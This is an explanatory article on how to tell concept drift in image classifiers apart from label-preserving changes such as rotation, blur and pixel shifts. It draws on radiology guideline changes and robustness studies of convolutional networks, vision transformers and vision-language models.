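# Concept drift and label-preserving image changes: how to tell them apart in image classifiers

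## What a classifier learns and how its data can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image a label from a fixed list, such as the digit in a scanned postcode or the density of tissue in a mammogram. Its developers collect images, have people attach the correct label to each, and adjust the parameters of a model (now usually a neural network) until its outputs match those labels as often as possible. The trained model estimates the relationship between images and their correct labels, which exists independently of the model. Statisticians write this relationship, or labelling rule, as P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the image X. For a clearly written 3, the rule gives the label "3" a probability close to 1. For a scrawl that half of all readers take for a 1 and half for a 7, it gives each of those labels a probability of 0.5, and no classifier can be right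 about such scrawls more than half the time.

Developers usually freeze a classifier after training and then deploy it, but the images keep changing, and so do the habits of the people who judge them. If accuracy (the share of images that the classifier labels correctly) then falls, the correct label for a given image may have changed, which is concept drift. Or the images may look different, because someone tilted the scanner or bought a new camera, while their correct labels stay the same. Both problems can reduce accuracy by the same amount, but they need different repairs, because only concept drift makes some of the old labelled images misleading.

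### Three ways for the data to change

One mathematical object, the joint distribution P(X,Y), describes all the data that a classifier meets. It gives the probability of drawing a particular image together with a particular label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y\mid X)\,P(X) = P(X\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

The first product, P(X)P(Y|X), describes drawing an image and then labelling it with the labelling rule P(Y|X). The second, P(Y)P(X|Y), describes drawing a class and then an image from that class. Both products describe the same data. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on software that tracks what students have learned, defines three kinds of change by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

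Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not. For example, a post office's new scanner might slightly blur every digit, but a blurred 4 is still a 4. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. If the same post office takes over a district whose postcodes contain many nines, nines become more common but look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. Suppose the staff of a wildlife survey start labelling photographs of young deer "fawn" instead of "deer". The camera and the animals haven't changed, but a classifier trained on the old labels is now wrong about every young deer.

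That last definition is strict because it requires the images to stay the same. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) defines real drift, another name for concept drift, as any change in P(Y|X), whether or not the images also change. This looser definition is more useful in practice because the labeling rule and the camera can both change in the same month.

Label shift, a change in how common the classes are, can also change the labelling rule P(Y|X). This follows from Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y)P(Y)/P(X), which comes from rearranging the two products. If sevens become three times as common as ones, the probability that the scrawl that could equally be a 1 or a 7 is a 7 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the definitions of the digits stay the same. The probability does not change for an image that only one class could have produced. The effect is therefore slight for clearly written digits, but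 it may be larger for ambiguous medical images.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* ranks concept drift as perhaps the hardest of these changes to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which a supervised model is trained to estimate. This ranking does not imply that concept drift reduces accuracy more than the other changes do.

### Swapped names and rotated digits

A classifier that reads handwritten digits without error scores 100% on a test set of 1,000 images, 100 for each digit from 0 to 9. If people then start calling the old 3 a "5", the old 5 an "8" and the old 8 a "3", the images and the classifier's outputs stay the same, but the correct labels for 300 images change. The classifier now gets those 300 wrong, and its accuracy drops to 70%. Researchers call this kind of exchange a label permutation and use it as an artificial form of concept drift.

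Restore the old names and rotate the images instead, by an angle that the classifier handles badly. Suppose that it now misreads 300 of the 1,000. Accuracy is 70% again. But a tilted 3 is still a 3, so the rotation is a label-preserving transformation: a change to an image after which its correct label is the same as before. (Some rotations do change the label, as anyone who has turned a 6 upside down will know. The angle here is a modest one.)

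| | Three names swapped | Images rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mix of images | same | different |
| How common each label is | same | same |
| Labelling rule | different for three digits | same |
| Images that carry a given label | different for three labels | different |
| Accuracy of the old classifier | 70% | 70% |
| Old labels that are now wrong | 300 of 1,000 | none |

The second row holds because the classes are balanced. Each name covers 100 images before the swap and 100 after it, so counting labels cannot detect the swap. The last row matters most for repair. If an engineer retrains on the old collection after the name swap, 30% of the labels are wrong. After the rotation, every old label is still right, and the engineer can keep it even for a rotated copy of the old image. If someone knows that the names were swapped, a short table that renames three of the outputs restores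 accuracy to 100% without retraining.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), a paper on choosing a response to drift under a limited budget, defines the same two constructions formally. For covariate shift, it replaces each image x with T(x; α) and keeps the label y, where T is a transformation such as blur, noise or a change of background, and α sets its strength. For concept drift, it keeps x and replaces y with π(y), where π is a permutation of the class names. The paper describes the labelling rule under T as only "approximately stable", which is sensible because enough blur will turn any digit into a grey patch that nobody can label.

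A gradual version of the name swap gives each image its new label with probability α and its old one otherwise, while α climbs from 0 to 1. For the digits, the old classifier's accuracy is 1 − 0.3α, or 85% at the halfway point. Retraining cannot raise accuracy above 85% at that point, because identical images of a 3 are labeled "3" half the time and "5" the other half. Perfect accuracy becomes possible again only when α reaches 1. *CaDrift* (2026), which presents a generator of artificial drifting data, uses the term gradual drift only for a period like this, when two concepts coexist. Abrupt drift happens in a single step, incremental drift changes the concept slightly at every step, and recurrent drift brings back an old concept.

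### A documented change: breast density

Unlike the names of digits, medical grading rules change outside the laboratory. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® Atlas* (2013) is the fifth edition of a standard for reporting breast images. Under this standard, a radiologist assigns each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) to one of four density categories, from almost entirely fatty to extremely dense. The category matters because dense tissue can hide a small tumour.

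The fourth edition, published in 2003, tied the categories to the percentage of dense tissue, with cut-offs at 25, 50 and 75%, according to the review *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* In 2013 the college removed the percentages and emphasized masking, which is whether the dense tissue could obscure a small mass. The caption of one illustration in the Atlas assigns the examination to the third category, "heterogeneously dense", "even though far less than 50% of the volume" of the denser breast is dense tissue. Under the 2003 cut-offs, the same image would have been in a lower category.

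In *Effects of Changes in BI-RADS Density Assessment Guidelines (Fourth Versus Fifth Edition)* (2016), five radiologists read the same 104 examinations four times, twice under each edition. They called more of the examinations dense under the fifth edition (p < 0.0001). The images were identical, so the difference came from a change in the labelling rule. The labels also became less consistent. On the weighted kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, agreement between a reader's two readings under the same edition fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and agreement between readers fell from 0.65 to 0.57.

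The radiology news site AuntMinnie reported a similar comparison on 200 screening mammograms, which Leah Portnow was to present at a conference. The radiologists put 46.7% of the images in the two dense categories under the fourth edition and 57% under the fifth. A classifier that perfectly reproduced the fourth-edition readings would therefore disagree with at least a tenth of the fifth-edition readings.

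These experiments probably give an upper limit on the change in clinics, because the readers were deliberately applying one text and then the other. In routine practice, radiologists can carry on as before when the text changes. When the college introduced the percentage ranges in 2003, it expected radiologists to spread their assessments more evenly across the four categories than the historical pattern of roughly 10, 40, 40 and 10%. Data from 3,865,070 screening examinations between 1996 and 2008 showed essentially no change. A classifier learns from the labels that people actually give, so a new guideline is a reason to suspect concept drift, but only newly labelled images can confirm it.

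The Atlas also reports that some breasts look more or less dense on a digital mammogram than on film, but the American College of Radiology noted no change in the distribution across density categories when clinics compared the two. This is what we would expect if the images had changed but the labelling rule had not, although a stable distribution does not prove that each breast kept its category.

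The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) keeps the density categories but changes other rules. Radiologists should now call a "microlobulated" mass margin "indistinct", which is close to a pure change of name. A solitary dilated duct used to be suspicious unless the radiologist could show a benign cause. It can now count as benign if the patient has no symptoms and the images show no other suspicious feature, with an exception for a first examination, so the medical judgement about the same picture has changed. The mass shape "lobular", which the college dropped in 2013, has returned as "lobulated", which is a small real-life example of recurrent drift.

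### Where the terms came from

The phrase "concept drift" goes back at least to 1986, when "Tracking Concept Drift" appeared in the subtitle of Schlimmer and Granger's *Beyond Incremental Processing* (1986). Their *Incremental Learning from Noisy Data* (1986) described STAGGER, a program that learned categories from one example at a time and revised them when they stopped working. Schlimmer and Granger wanted to distinguish drift from noise, so that a failed prediction could be identified as either a random exception or a sign that the concept had begun to change.

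Present-day definitions would put their two illustrations in different categories. In the first, combinations of weather readings that used to predict rain may no longer do so after a volcanic eruption, which is a change in P(Y|X). In the second, a fox must revise its model of prey as a rabbit's coat turns brown in summer and loses the brown in winter. The rabbit is prey all year and only its appearance changes, so the fox's problem is closer to that of the rotated digits than to that of the swapped names.

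In *Effective Learning in Dynamic Environments by Explicit Context Tracking* (1993), Widmer and Kubat distinguished two types of concept drift. Real concept drift reflects changes in the world, such as a change in what people mean by "modern music". Virtual concept drift occurs only in the computer model of that world, and can arise because the training examples come in a skewed order or because the model's features leave out something relevant. Widmer and Kubat warned that the two types cannot always be clearly separated.

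The missing-feature case became the centre of their 1996 paper. Widmer and Kubat, in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, traced drift to a context that the learner cannot observe. "Mild weather" means one thing in Siberia and another in Central Africa. In a more technical example, a program had to recognise overloaded machines in a computer cluster from the lengths of their queues, while the correct answer also depended on the type of work, which was not among its inputs. If C stands for the hidden context, the labelling rule that the learner faces is an average over contexts:

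$$P(Y\mid X) = \sum_{c} P(Y\mid X, C=c)\,P(C=c\mid X)$$

The left-hand side of the formula can change when the mix of contexts changes, even if the rule within each context stays constant. Breast density is a good example. If the classifier's inputs include the edition of the guideline, the new reading of an old mammogram no longer counts as drift. Whether a labelling rule has changed therefore depends partly on what X includes.

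"Virtual drift" has since acquired a narrower meaning. In current usage, including in *CaDrift* and Oda, it means a change in P(X), which is the same thing as covariate shift. In *CaDrift*'s example, what counts as a car stays the same whatever the weather. A skewed order of examples would still count as virtual drift, but a missing feature might not, because to the learner it can look exactly like a change in P(Y|X), which now defines real drift. Authors still define concept drift in conflicting ways, and some of the confusion dates back to the earlier usage.

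Oda insists on the distinction because real drift calls for retraining, whereas virtual drift calls for reweighting the old data or collecting more. Retraining in response to virtual drift wastes labels and can harm calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For the rotated digits, however, reweighting can't help if the old data contains no tilted digits.

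## Why classifiers trained on undistorted images fail on rotated and distorted ones

A tilted digit keeps its label, so the failure must come from how the classifier learns. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ until the average penalty on n labelled images is as small as possible:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here x_i is a training image, y_i is its correct label, f_θ(x_i) is the network's output, and ℓ is the penalty for a mismatch. The formula includes only the training images. If every digit in them is upright, two networks could give the same outputs on all of them even though one classifies tilted digits perfectly and the other does no better than chance. Both would have the same training error, so minimizing it would not favor the better network.

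How a network treats a tilted digit depends on its architecture and on what the training images included. Engineers expected convolution to make an object's position irrelevant, and data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, to handle much of the remaining variation. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, examined both and found that neither was enough, even for a shift of one pixel.

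### Shifts, convolution and subsampling

A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detector, or filter, at every position in the image and stores the responses in a grid called a feature map. When a digit moves five pixels to the right, its responses move five pixels to the right as well. Many networks then add up or average each map into a single number. If r(x) is the response at position x and the image shifts by δ, then

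$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

so the total is the same wherever the digit sits, provided that it stays in the frame. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima made this argument for his neocognitron, a forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

The argument doesn't apply to rotation. Rotating an image changes the direction of its strokes as well as their position, and a filter for vertical strokes responds weakly to diagonal ones wherever they are. The network may also have a filter for diagonal strokes, but that filter adds to a different total, which later layers may treat as evidence for a different digit. Vision transformers, a newer design that cuts the image into patches and relates them to each other, have no built-in invariance to rotation either.

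Even for shifts, the argument holds only if the network does not subsample, and most networks do, to save computation. A layer with a stride of two, for example, keeps only every second position in the feature map. Azulay and Weiss describe a detector that fires only when part of an object is exactly at the centre of its field of view. With a stride of two, the response is kept only if that part lies on an even pixel, so a one-pixel shift can switch the total on or off. Strides multiply across layers. In InceptionResNetV2 the overall factor is 60, so exact invariance holds for only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts.

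Signal engineers call this aliasing. It happens when a system samples a signal at less than twice the signal's highest frequency, and the usual cure is to blur before sampling. Blurring is a complete cure in a linear system, but a neural network also contains nonlinear steps, which can undo it. A small calculation by Azulay and Weiss follows two signals, each a single spike, that differ by a shift of one position:

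| Step | First signal | Shifted signal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Blur | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 |
| Keep every second value | 1 6 1 0 | 0 4 4 0 |
| Total so far | 8 | 8 |
| Set values below 5 to zero | 0 6 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Final total | 6 | 0 |

After blurring and sampling, the two totals still agree. The threshold then separates them completely.

To see how often this matters, the two researchers took six ready-made networks and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. They shifted or rescaled each photograph by one pixel, which no person would notice, and counted how often the network's top label changed. When they had shrunk the photograph and placed it in a larger black frame, the rate approached 30% for some networks. For ordinary crops it was between 5 and 14% on the three networks in their main comparison.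 (A changed label is not always a wrong one, since the first label may have been the mistake.)

Two further experiments support the explanation. Classifiers that used features from the early layers changed their predictions less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers, where more subsampling had taken place. The researchers also trained a small network without subsampling on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as its counterpart with subsampling, but this design requires too much computation for full-sized photographs.

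### Why augmentation covers mainly familiar images

The developers trained these networks on randomly placed crops, so an image and the same image shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training. Azulay and Weiss point to photographers' habits to explain why the networks still didn't learn to ignore such shifts. Almost every ImageNet picture of a Tibetan terrier, for example, is a centred close-up of the dog's face. A network can reach zero training error by ignoring small shifts only in centred close-ups, so training doesn't push it to ignore shifts of a small terrier at the edge of a field.

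They tested this by changing the size of the photograph inside the black frame. At about 220 pixels across, close to the networks' input size, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was roughly 30% for the more modern networks. To check whether the black frame itself was causing the changes, they also scored unframed crops by their similarity to the ten most similar training images. The label almost never changed for the most typical crops, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical.

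In CIFAR-10 experiments with controlled augmentation, adding shrunken and shifted copies to the training data made one network's predictions more stable on shrunken images, and adding enlarged copies made another's more stable on enlarged images. Neither network showed signs of a general invariance to shifts. For the rotated digits, this suggests that training on rotations of up to 15 degrees would help little at 60 degrees, which limits the use of augmentation to repair a classifier.

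### Where a transformed image lands

A network turns each image into an embedding, and its last layer draws boundaries between classes in the embedding space. Training places those boundaries where they separate the training images. The boundaries also extend into regions with no training images, where they may not separate the classes correctly.

An invented example with two numbers shows what can follow. Suppose that the embedding of a digit records how much vertical stroke and how much diagonal stroke it contains, and that the network uses the first number as its score for "1" and the second as its score for "7". The usual formula for turning scores s into a probability is

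$$p(\text{"1"}) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_7}}$$

If a network gives an upright 1 a score of 5 for "1" and 1 for "7", softmax converts these scores to a 98% probability for "1". When the digit is tilted until both scores are 3, both labels get a probability of 50%. When it is tilted further and the scores become 1 and 5, "7" gets 98%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, not on how far the embedding lies from those of the training images, so a digit unlike any training image can still be labeled with very high confidence.

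In practice, rotating an image changes its embedding. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, rotated printed and handwritten characters and compared the embeddings before and after by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They tested four widely used encoders, the networks that produce embeddings for other systems: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder inside the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and fell at larger angles, most steeply for DINOv2, especially on printed letters. For characters from less common scripts, the decline was uneven, so the angle alone does not determine how far an embedding moves.

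A classifier's label stays the same if an image's embedding moves without crossing a decision boundary. A measurement on DINOv2 suggests that a 90-degree rotation can move embeddings far enough to change the labels. *What DINO saw* (2026), a paper on position codes in vision transformers, rotated photographs by 90 degrees, computed an embedding for each patch, rotated the grid of embeddings back, and used a simple classifier to label every patch. The overlap between predicted and true object regions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Since every patch was back in its proper place, the contents of the embeddings must have changed. The position codes are unlikely to be the cause, because the overlap fell about as much in a variant without them, from 0.757 to 0.436.

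Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, linked the movement of embeddings to accuracy more directly, for nine corruptions that did not include rotation. They embedded versions of the same image altered at different strengths, for example with increasing blur, and computed the radius of the smallest ball that encloses all the embeddings. Accuracy on the altered images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, although for one CLIP model, out-of-focus blur spread the embeddings most but frosted-glass blur reduced accuracy more.

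### What rotation costs

*Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (Maheshwari, 2022) has the clearest table of accuracy losses by rotation angle. Maheshwari transformed all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and recorded how often standard networks, with their published parameters, gave the correct top label. The networks included ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are convolutional networks with 50 and 152 layers, and ViT-B/16, which is a vision transformer.

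| Change to the image | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.6% |
| Rotated 5° | 75.5% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Rotated 10° | 74.5% | 77.1% | 74.4% |
| Rotated 25° | 69.4% | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| Rotated 45° | 60.9% | 65.9% | 59.9% |
| Rotated 90° | 49.7% | 53.4% | 46.5% |
| Mirrored top to bottom | 51.6% | 54.1% | 46.9% |
| Mirrored left to right | 75.9% | 78.3% | 76.5% |

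These rotations are clockwise; for ResNet-152, anticlockwise ones gave results within 0.3 points. ResNet-152 loses only 1.2 points over the first 10 degrees, but another 11 over the next 35. The transformer loses more at 90 degrees than either convolutional network, so the weakness is not limited to convolutional networks.

The two mirrored rows are perhaps the best evidence for the account given so far. Flipping an image left to right lowers accuracy by less than a quarter of a point, while flipping it upside down lowers accuracy by 24 to 30 points, even though both flips rearrange the pixels equally thoroughly. Training images often include both left-facing and right-facing views, because cars and dogs face both ways in photographs and developers routinely add left-right mirrored copies, but they rarely include upside-down scenes.

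Rotating a rectangular picture by 45 degrees cuts off its corners and leaves blank triangles, which may cause part of the loss at that angle. Rotating a square picture by 90 degrees does neither, so the larger loss at 90 degrees is probably due to orientation alone.

Accuracy also falls slowly at first under other changes. Shifting the image sideways by 10% of its width lowered ResNet-152's accuracy by half a point, and shifting it by half its width lowered accuracy by 28 points, though the larger shift may have moved much of the object out of the frame. Shrinking the image to half its size lowered accuracy by 14 points.

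These networks are now old, but *Which Way Is Up?* (November 2026), a paper on models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from several photographs, says that image classifiers still lose accuracy on rotated photographs and that augmentation helps only a little. It bases this claim on earlier work.

### Random angles and the worst angle

A loss "under rotation" can mean several things. Maheshwari turned every photograph by the same angle, as a crooked scanner would. A tester might instead draw a new angle α at random for each image, or look for the angle that does the most damage to each one. With T(x; α) for the rotated image, the last two give

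$$A_{\text{random}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\mathbf 1\{f(T(x;\alpha))=y\}\big], \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\min_{\alpha}\mathbf 1\{f(T(x;\alpha))=y\}\Big]$$

where the bold 1 counts a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Worst-case accuracy can never exceed random accuracy, but the gap between them can be anything. Suppose that a digit classifier is right 90% of the time over ten possible angles. If a tenth of the digits fail at every angle and the rest never fail, worst-case accuracy is also 90%. If every digit fails at exactly one angle, it is zero.

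In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) introduced this kind of adversary to the study of rotations and shifts. Most earlier work on adversaries had concerned tiny changes to individual pixels, which an attacker finds by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Engstrom and colleagues found that gradient methods cannot reliably find the worst rotation or shift, so a gradient search that finds no harmful angle is weak evidence that none exists. A tester can instead try a dense grid of combinations, since there are only an angle and two offsets to choose.

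For a scanner or a roadside camera, the angles that matter are usually random or fixed, because nobody is choosing them to cause an error, but they can still do harm. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that a driver might meet, such as a school bus and a traffic light, and tested the classifier Inception-v3 on the images. In views common in ImageNet, the classifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 77% on real photographs, so the renderings were realistic enough. When the researchers chose positions and orientations at random, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of them for the median object.

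That figure is an average over random poses, although Alcorn and colleagues call the failures adversarial. It overstates the effect of orientation alone, because they also varied the distance from the camera, and correct answers clustered where the object was close. The random poses also include ones rarely seen in practice, such as an upside-down bus on a road. Accuracy was far higher for ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every side, as one would expect if unfamiliar views cause the errors. In a separate search for the smallest harmful change, the researchers found cases where turning a correctly recognised object by about 8 to 10 degrees was enough to cause an error.

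In the same experiment, the median probability that Inception-v3 gave its top label was 0.41 when the label was right and 0.21 when it was wrong, so low confidence was some indication of error. But confident errors, with a probability of at least 0.7, occurred throughout the range of poses. The typical object received 240 different wrong labels at that level of confidence, and an alarm that fires only on low confidence would miss all of those errors.

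Of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified, ResNet-50 also misclassified 99.4% and the older AlexNet 99.9%. Both networks were trained on ImageNet. Agreement between two networks trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### One-pixel shifts in larger models

Many researchers hoped that larger and more varied training sets would remove this brittleness. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this on DINOv2 and on OpenCLIP, which was trained on two billion image-caption pairs. They imitated a very slight camera turn by shifting 1,000 ImageNet photographs sideways by one pixel, so that one column of pixels left the picture and a new column entered on the other side. The object stayed fully in view in every photograph.

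They measured stability by whether the label stays the same and, more strictly, by whether the embedding still has the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 other images of the same class. The stricter measure matters to anyone who builds a different system on the embedding.

| Share unchanged after a one-pixel shift | Random shift | Worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, label | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 84.8% | 62.4% |
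| OpenCLIP, label | 94.4% | 85.4% |
| OpenCLIP, nearest neighbour | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection, label | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection, nearest neighbour | 98.0% | 94.7% |

The paper's headline figure of about 40% is the share of images whose nearest neighbour changes under the worst one-pixel shift. DINOv2's label changes for 2.4% of images under a random shift and 6.5% under the worst. If each of the eight possible one-pixel shifts, counting diagonals, independently changed the label 2.4% of the time, about 18% of images would change label under at least one shift. The lower figure of 6.5% suggests that the failures are concentrated in a small set of images, probably those already close to a decision boundary.

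The last two rows show the remedy that Shifman and Weiss propose. A fixed formula scores every 140-by-140-pixel crop of a 224-by-224 image, and the network receives only the highest-scoring crop. The score need not have anything to do with the object; one version multiplies the pixels by a fixed set of random numbers. A slightly shifted image contains nearly all the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest and the network receives identical pixels.

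The guarantee comes from counting. The original image and its eight shifted versions contain 87² different crops between them, and 83² of these appear in all nine. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere, it is the same for every version with a probability of at least

$$\left(\frac{83}{87}\right)^2 \approx 0.91$$

In practice the results are better than this, because a good network often gives the same label to two different crops. The method needs no retraining and lowers DINOv2's accuracy only from 84.1% to 82.7%, though a label it keeps stable can still be wrong. The guarantee weakens quickly for larger shifts, falling to 42% at nine pixels. The method also cannot help with the rotated digits, because a tilted image does not contain the crops of the upright one.

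### Blur, noise and what counts as unfamiliar

Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C (2019) applies noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as compression to the ImageNet validation photographs, at five strengths each. It became the standard test of whether a network trained on clean photographs could classify corrupted ones, and many networks that did well on ImageNet did badly on it.

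The ImageNet-C test depends on its corruptions being absent from the training data. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that this no longer holds, because developers now train on huge collections of web images, where blur and heavy compression are common. They searched the LAION collection for the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found examples. A high score on ImageNet-C might therefore reflect training on similar corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

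Li and colleagues' replacement, LAION-C, uses six distortions that hardly occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The test has more than 130,000 images in 16 broad classes, such as dog and boat. A large vision transformer that scored 99.8% on the undistorted photographs scored 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on photographs covered with stickers. After they trained it on the same kinds of distortion, those scores rose to 80.6% and 67.4%, so many of the images it had misclassified still contained enough information to identify the correct label.

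They also showed the images to 19 people in a dark laboratory, for up to 2.5 seconds each. People had easily beaten networks in such comparisons a few years earlier, but this time the best models matched or beat the best human observer on most distortions. People still did better on the strongest version of the vertical lines. The researchers tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the results reflect the field in early 2025 and probably understate what newer models can do.

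Common corruptions still reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested a CLIP model that chose among class names without special training, and frosted-glass blur reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model was more robust. Its accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.2% under out-of-focus blur, the worst of the nine corruptions, and by 0.2 points under a change of contrast.

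So whether a blurred photograph is unusual depends on the images a classifier was trained on. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) relative to those images, and developers who build on someone else's encoder may not know what they were.

### Recognising a rotated image and naming its angle

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, have led to new rotation tests. Many of these measure whether a model can identify the rotation, which is a different task from classifying what the picture shows. An embedding that was perfectly invariant to rotation would let a classifier ignore the angle, but a system that relied on that embedding alone could not tell which way up the picture was.

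*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a photograph had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees anticlockwise. On a set of 50 photographs, GPT-5 recognised all the upright ones and 81% of the upside-down ones. It was right on 41% of the 90-degree turns and 59% of the 270-degree turns, where guessing would give 25%. Human evaluators scored at least 97% at every angle. The model scores apply only to models from 2025 and do not measure classification, since a model that confuses 90-degree and 270-degree turns may still correctly identify a man on a couch.

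*Rotated, but How Far?* (October 2026) reports a similar weakness in estimating angles. Nine open-source models averaged 84.2% accuracy at telling whether an object had rotated, but 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks that required judging how far. On those two tasks, chance was 33.3% and people scored about 90%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern.

In a task between recognition and measurement, Qiu and colleagues asked models whether rotating one image could produce another. For photographs turned by quarter-turns, GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the true matches. For handwritten letters turned by 10 to 90 degrees, the closest case to the rotated digits, it recognised 39%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 37%. Both models rarely accepted a false match, so they were mostly answering "no". Models did better when asked whether two images contained the same object than when asked whether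 one was a rotated version of the other, so a low score doesn't prove that the model failed to read the letter.

In *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (June 2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues showed nine models an image of a string of characters and asked what it would read as upside down. The best model was right 6.1% of the time. When the researchers turned the image upside down themselves, most of the models read the string correctly more than 90% of the time, about as often as they read the original.

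Wang and colleagues used only characters that become readable characters when turned by 180 degrees, as a 6 becomes a 9, so the turned image looks like an ordinary upright string. A model can read it without tolerating rotation, which means that last result doesn't prove these models can read rotated text. The turn also generally changes the correct answer, and in those cases a classifier that ignored the rotation and kept its old answer would be wrong.

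## When a rotation or distortion keeps the correct label

Researchers who study drift need to know what changed in their data, so they usually make the change themselves. They simulate covariate shift by altering each image and keeping its old label, and concept drift by leaving the images unchanged and reassigning the class labels. When an image is altered, its old label is still correct only if the image still shows the same class. A slight tilt doesn't change the class, but a half-turn can make a 9 look like a 6, and heavy blur can make an image unrecognizable.

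### How benchmarks assign the labels

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* trains software to recognise types of drift, using 200 generated streams of 1,500 images for each of three image collections. In each stream, the change begins between the 300th and 600th image. For CIFAR photographs, covariate shift means noise, motion blur or a change of brightness, at a severity from 0 to 5, and concept drift means a random shuffle of the class names that moves at least two of them.

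Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue with and without tumour, illustrates how much judgement these constructions involve. To simulate covariate shift, the researchers blended each image with a copy in altered stain colours and kept the label, reasoning that colours vary between sites but the diagnosis does not. To simulate concept drift, they flipped some labels at random because they judged that permuting two classes would make no sense. In one description in the paper, the flip probability is 10 or 20%. In another, it rises with the strength of the drift, and labels are flipped only for images on which the original model had low confidence.

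Flipping 10% of labels meets the definition of concept drift, because an image that was certain to be labelled "tumour" now has only a 0.9 probability of getting that label. But "tumour" is still the best prediction for that image, so retraining could not recover the lost accuracy. The best prediction changes only when the flip probability passes 50%.

The recipe for covariate shift gives an altered image the original's label without checking that the label still fits. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, also assumes that the label still fits when using rotated digits and photographs as cases of pure covariate shift. This is reasonable at 90 degrees, one of the angles Oda used, because a 6 turned that far doesn't look like a 9, but it needs checking at 180 degrees, where a 6 can look like a 9.

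### A condition for leaving the rule unchanged

Suppose that a transformation T is invertible, which means that another transformation, T⁻¹, undoes it. Every image passes through T and keeps its label. An image that now looks like x looked like T⁻¹x before the change, so its label follows the old rule for that earlier image:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y=y\mid X=x) = P_{\text{old}}(Y=y\mid X=T^{-1}x)$$

The labelling rule therefore stays the same at x only if

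$$P_{\text{old}}(Y=y\mid X=x) = P_{\text{old}}(Y=y\mid X=T^{-1}x)\quad\text{for every label } y$$

The old rule must give the same label to the changed picture as to the original.

An 8 passes this test for a half-turn because it looks like an 8 both ways up. A 9 fails because the turned picture looks like a 6, and the old rule labels it "6". A 4 is harder to judge because an upside-down 4 looks like no upright digit. The old data contain no picture like it, so they don't determine the left-hand side of the condition. Someone has to decide its label, and most people would say that it is still a 4.

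Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) name these cases in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*. If a classifier is designed to ignore half-turns, they call its invariance correct for an 8, which keeps its label when turned, incorrect for a 6 or 9, which turns into the other digit, and extrinsic for a 4, whose turned image lies outside the data. They define these types image by image, so invariance to one transformation can be correct for some images in a collection and incorrect for others.

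### The 6 and the 9

In an idealised dataset, all ten digits are equally common and a 9 turned upside down is identical to a 6. If someone rotates every image by 180 degrees and keeps the original labels, each image that looks like a 6 is now labelled "9", and each that looks like a 9 is labelled "6". For those two digits, swapping the labels without rotating the images would give the same result. A test that used only 6s and 9s could not distinguish the two changes, but one that included 4s could, because only rotation would turn them upside down.

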